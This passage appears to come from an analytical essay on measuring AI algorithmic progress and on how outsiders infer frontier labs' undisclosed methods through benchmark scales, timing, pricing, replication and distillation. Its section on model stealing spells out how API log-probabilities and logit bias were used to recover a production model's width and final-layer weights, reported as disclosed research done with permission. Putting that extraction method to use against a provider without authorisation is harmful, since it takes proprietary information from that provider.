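Some evidence suggests that the actual bias makes progress look too fast. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which compare models trained with identical methods, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means they overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Because the correction applies to the growth rate, it divides the logarithm of 22,000 by nine, which reduces the total gain to about 3×.

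A total of 3× is implausibly low, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain from the transformer alone, even in tiny models and without extrapolation. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. But a far smaller correction would remove the unexplained part, since the 22,000× falls to 3,360× if the estimated growth rate is 23% too high. If the bias runs the other way, the unexplained part is larger than it appears.

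Anson Ho, the study's first author, has accepted the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in writing for Epoch AI. The same problem affects the regression on 809 models. Its company effects account for lasting differences between developers, but a lab can still decide how much to spend on a particular training run after seeing how well its latest methods work in small experiments.

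### Progress since 2023

Estimates for recent years are even less certain. Those that Ho collected all rely on data from existing models and range from 1.1× to 300× a year. None fully captures improvements in post-training. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

Comparing models from the same company doesn't require an estimate of how companies differ. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From models like these, Epoch AI estimates progress of roughly 2× to 5× a year. The estimate includes everything OpenAI learned between 2020 and 2025, published or not, and everything it took from others.

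Nanochat, a fully public program by former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a sense of what open knowledge can achieve. Karpathy says it trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from more efficient code. The last three multiply to 100, so public software and data would have improved by about 1.9× a year.

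Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the frontier labs were improving by about 4× a year. The nanochat figure of 1.9× is roughly half of that in log terms. The other half is not necessarily due to secret methods, because nanochat is a very small model and a published method such as the transformer gives larger gains to a lab with more compute. Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware improvements as algorithmic progress. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average over many years.

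Outsiders can also mistake old methods for unpublished advances. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use the same methods but ever more compute. These models become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but don't improve when measured against ordinary transformers. If outsiders use an old design as the baseline, they will find rapid algorithmic progress at a lab that has discovered nothing new, because it is using more compute.

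Much recent progress may also come from data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to explain by differences in architecture. He thinks better data, including synthetic data, probably explains most of the difference, though he isn't sure the numbers add up. Labs are especially secretive about data, and an outsider can't isolate its effect in an experiment without the dataset.

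### Published methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

One can also list the methods that developers say they used, rather than estimate total progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open-weight models of their time and had detailed technical reports. The count includes innovations inherited from three earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper used.

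The list includes the transformer and methods for splitting text into tokens, stabilising the signal inside a network and dividing a training run among many chips. Like Cottier and colleagues' record of adoption, it counts papers that developers used, a tiny part of the AI literature. It also covers many more methods than Gundlach and colleagues could test.

Barnett's catalogue omits the frontier labs' private work because it excludes closed models and all post-training methods. An unpublished innovation could appear only if Meta or DeepSeek revealed it. Developers also tend to cite their own organisations, and five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Nobody can use the count to calculate what share of their innovations the frontier labs disclose, because the number of innovations in the closed models is unknown.

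A company might not keep a secret method to itself for long if outsiders can rediscover it with little compute. Google developed the original transformer on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments in the paper. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A university could repeat work on that scale.

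That protection is weakening, because among innovations that required a measurable amount of training, the compute used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need roughly 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, more than most academic groups can afford. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests on large models. A list of innovations would also omit what may be a lab's most valuable secret, the knowledge of which published ideas still work at the largest scale.

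### A capability scale built from test scores

Benchmark scores are the one kind of evidence that labs still supply in large quantities, and outsiders can often produce their own. The difficulty is that each benchmark is useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, so no single test can track progress over a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, solves this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale:

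score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so the equation predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it predicts 93%. These scores are close, but harder benchmarks separate the two models clearly. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

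The calculation uses neither papers nor training compute. It puts the rise in the best models' capabilities at 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a single number can't capture every skill. Claude models, for example, do better than the scale predicts on a coding test and worse on one that involves images.

Estimating algorithmic progress from the scale does require compute:

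C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding more, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed groups of models that used the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three groups, all from Meta's Llama series, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

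The estimate is sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, using Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×. The estimate also uses Meta's models to judge how much compute helps OpenAI and Google, and relies on outside estimates of how much compute those labs used.

By this measure, better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units. Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but their 7.5-fold shared gain over about 19 months is roughly 3.6× a year, well within the range of the capability scale. The main difference is their 5,000-fold growth in compute between Llama 2 70B, which was behind the frontier, and GPT-4.5, whose compute is a guess. The more balanced split is more plausible, although the part due to methods and data still combines published and secret advances.

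The capability scale is more useful for detecting changes in the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone* found that growth at the frontier almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to December 2021, also dated the change to April 2024. It used a rescaled version of the measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also sped up in 2024, by 40%.

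Paper-based measures show no similar acceleration for the frontier labs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's paper count fell, and companies working alone had fewer of the most-cited papers than in 2022. Capability growth accelerated while the labs' visible research shrank, which would be expected if the labs were publishing a smaller share of their work. This doesn't prove that they were, because a lab can also make faster progress by using more compute on a method it already has.

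The timing suggests that reasoning models are one cause. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A count of 2024 papers would have missed most of the importance of OpenAI's unpublished method, but its effect appeared in the index as soon as outsiders could test the models.

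The index has kept rising since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, on its release on 9 November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. A trend of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 in June would have reached only about 168. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. More training compute, better data or a new training method could also have produced it, and Anthropic has published too little about its recent models for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

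## Probing and replicating single models to recover undisclosed methods

Outsiders can also learn about a lab's unpublished work from a single released model. They can query it and time its answers, or try to build another model that performs as well. Queries have revealed some models' sizes almost exactly, but it is much harder to recover how a developer trained a model.

### Finding a model's width from its word scores

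A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks the next token from those with high scores. To calculate the scores, it first turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g, then multiplies this by a fixed matrix W:

z = W × g

The result z contains one score per token. The number h is called the model's width. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the width is usually a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

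Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. An outsider who sends it three prompts can see the scores but not the hidden vectors.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The scores for the third prompt equal twice the scores for the first minus the scores for the second. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows, because only two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The table of scores therefore has rank two, which is the width of the model.

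For a real model, the outsider collects slightly more lists of scores than the model's width and calculates their rank. Rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so the outsider looks for a sharp drop between real variation and noise. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on models of known width in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They got 2,047 for a model of width 2,048, and 757 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a nominal width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

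Companies selling access to models didn't show users all the models' scores. But OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the amount they had added. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 25,000 queries recover a complete list of scores.

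They tried the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the whole matrix W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
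| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would make the measurement too high. That reasoning is shaky, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

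A model's size depends on its number of layers as well as its width. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × width² parameters per layer, so a model with a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters if it has 32 layers and twice as many if it has 64. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They added that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token.

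After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that hiding the log-probabilities would raise the cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to $16,000. Removing the option to adjust scores would stop every method known at the time. A provider could also give false information. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random noise in extra dimensions.

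Even when it works, the method recovers only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives a reason. In a small artificial model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could recover them. These weights had no effect because the inputs used only eight of the model's 64 dimensions. A real model probably uses more of its weights, and Khilar does not prove a similar limit for realistic models.

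Even a complete copy of the weights wouldn't show how the company filtered its data or which experiments failed.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Other methods need only a model's written answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relies on the fact that a model has to store details such as the founding year of an obscure museum, because it can't work them out by reasoning. Earlier research found that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li asked models 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used 93 open-weight models to measure how the share of correct answers depends on model size.

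Li's estimates are rough, with a 90% interval that runs from about a third of the estimate to three times as much, so a model that appears to have 300 billion parameters could have from 100 billion to 900 billion. Models that often refuse to answer also look smaller than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly and version 4.8 only 61.9%, a fall that Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

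Li also found that newer open-weight models did no better on questions about obscure facts than older models of the same size, although scores on reasoning tests had improved quickly. These questions can therefore help separate the effect of size from that of methods. If a closed model does about as well as an open one on obscure facts but much better on reasoning tests, its developer probably has better methods or data.

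*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's minimum size from how well it continues passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The minimum was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. It was correct for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of their true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters but the same minimum as GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's minimum is weak evidence of its real size.

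### Price and speed

A model's speed limits how many active parameters it can have, because chips must read those parameters from memory to generate each token. For example, a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can read about 38 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter takes one byte and a user receives 100 tokens a second, the model can have at most about 380 billion active parameters. The limit is higher if the provider uses more chips, stores parameters in less space or has a small model draft several tokens at once.

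The price gives a second limit, provided the company doesn't sell at a loss. If an H200 costs $3 an hour and a million tokens sell for $10, the revenue covers 12,000 seconds on one chip. Each chip must therefore produce at least 83 tokens a second across all users, which is harder with a larger model.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served the model at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Epoch AI's model of serving costs, again assuming $3 an hour for an H200, suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which implies 225 billion for GPT-4o, and he rounded this to 200 billion.

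Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of roughly 100 billion to 400 billion parameters. It also depends on the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, and on OpenAI's profit per token. The estimate is for total parameters, so the number of active parameters could be much lower. Nikolić's independent method gives a compatible minimum of 111 billion for GPT-4o.

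The estimate revealed that the leading models had shrunk by about a factor of ten after growing about 15,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The labs hadn't announced this change. Erdil suggested several reasons for it, including the cost of serving many more customers and the use of larger models to train smaller ones. These are plausible, but we can't tell from a price list which mattered most.

Timing can also give clues about architecture. In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI sent prompts of up to 900,000 tokens to several models and measured the delay before the first word of the answer. It fitted the curve

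delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt. The squared term was clearly positive for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and close to zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt was already a million tokens long, another 10,000 tokens added 0.32 seconds for Sol and 0.13 seconds for Sonnet. At 100,000 tokens the two were almost equal.

Anthropic apparently relies much less on ordinary attention than OpenAI does. But several published designs would give a nearly straight line, and the measurements don't distinguish between them. Epoch AI also found that γ was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI may have changed the architecture between the two versions, or the hardware or software that runs the model.

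### Copies of AlphaFold 2 and o1

Researchers can try to replicate a system without knowing how it works. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein program, academics had come close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold. They knew some high-level features of DeepMind's design, such as its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or training method. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

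Epoch AI, reading the scores off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold at about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 at about 90%. It estimates that the academics who built RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, about half as much as DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2. The remaining difference in accuracy could therefore come from methods the academics didn't know, from their use of less compute, or from both.

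DeepSeek had no detailed account of OpenAI's training method when it released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. It trained R1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed. R1 therefore shows one way to train a reasoning model, but not whether OpenAI used the same method.

Just knowing that something is possible can save a lab a lot of research. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A lab that tries them in random order will spend $55 million on average to find the right one. A competitor that knows which one works will spend $10 million. A competitor that knows only that one of the ten works still has to search, but can fund the search with much less risk.

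Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister first ran one in 1954. It also repeats hearsay that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, though Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

These cases probably understate how long secrets last. Other researchers knew where to look because AlphaFold 2 and o1 both had striking results. But a better way to filter training data may produce only a slightly better model, so competitors would have no obvious reason to search for the cause. Outsiders also can't count failed attempts to copy a method they don't know exists.

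When a replication succeeds, other researchers gain a documented method they can build on, but the publication record may credit the wrong lab.

### How unpublished work spreads between labs

A result can also spread without publication, when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. Economists call the benefits to those companies spillovers. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether spillovers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu face.

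A lab with little compute could try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leading labs' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI argues that each of these closes the gap only if it helps that lab more than the leading ones. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

It argues that poorer labs are unlikely to invent better methods faster than richer ones. Although poorer labs have a strong incentive to save compute, and DeepSeek has made several important inventions, most research requires experiments that use compute, and some methods work better at larger scale. The richer labs also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

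Copying helps more, but the leading labs also copy, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring researchers from universities. A lab that copies a method must also train a new model, which might take three months, while its competitors keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need, though they may also be testing their own ideas.

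Epoch AI cites one study of spillovers in other industries. When companies with similar technology increased their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rose by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor substitute for compute efficiency, but an effect of this size seems unlikely to cancel a tenfold disadvantage.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Epoch AI finds the strongest case for distillation, which means training on a rival model's outputs. Distillation transfers some of the rival model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them.

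DeepSeek did this with its own models. It used R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
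| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The results depend heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model almost matched R1 on MATH but was far behind on GPQA. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by much more on a narrow one. It thinks this narrows but does not close a tenfold gap.

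Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models.

Shared mistakes are another possible sign of distillation. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two other models in 36% to 50% of cases. This is consistent with Baidu having trained ERNIE on a mixture of other models' outputs. Many of Li's comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, so most individual matches are only suggestive.

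### What the open-weight lag measures

If open-weight developers eventually learn what the closed labs know, the time they take to catch up might show how long secrets last. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

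The four-month and 8-point figures don't match well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts frontier progress at 14 points a year, so 8 points should take about seven months. Scores jump when companies release new models, which could explain much of the difference, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat four months as precise.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a furniture assembly test. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

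A larger problem is that open-weight models can lag even if the closed labs have no secrets. Suppose open-weight developers know every method but train with a tenth of the compute. Their models would then score 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units, lower on the capability scale based on benchmark scores. The frontier has risen by about 0.69 units a year since April 2024, so these models would be almost seven months behind.

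Buck Shlegeris noted that distillation has the opposite effect, hiding part of the gap in methods. The table combines the two effects to show how much of a four-month lag would still be due to differences in methods.

| Compute of open-weight developers | Value of distillation, as a multiple of compute | Expected lag with equal methods | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as closed labs | None | 0 months | 4 months |
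| One tenth | None | 6.7 months | −2.7 months |
| One tenth | 3× | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| One tenth | 10× | 0 months | 4 months |

A negative number would mean that open-weight developers had better methods. The same four-month lag is therefore compatible with closed labs being four months ahead in methods, level, or behind. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.168. With the value for Llama 3.1 alone, having a tenth of the compute would explain a lag of about four months instead of almost seven, and so would account for the entire observed lag.

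Some real models fit the second row, strange as it looks. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it and that OpenAI used about 11 times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Moonshot may have had more efficient methods than OpenAI had used five months earlier, or it may have benefited from distillation.

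Comparing closed labs with each other reduces the problem of unequal compute. The Decoder reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. A model typically kept first place for about seven weeks. Any advantage from secret methods was evidently too small to keep one lab in front for long. But a competitor can take the lead with different secret methods or a larger training run, so losing first place doesn't mean a lab's methods have leaked.

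The open-weight lag also depends on what companies choose to release. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, so the lag would be shorter if it released them all. The lag is also counted only from when a closed model appears in the comparison, which leaves out the time a lab kept its method secret. OpenAI had kept its reasoning method secret for at least ten months before it released o1, so DeepSeek released an open-weight model with similar abilities at least 14 months after OpenAI had the method.
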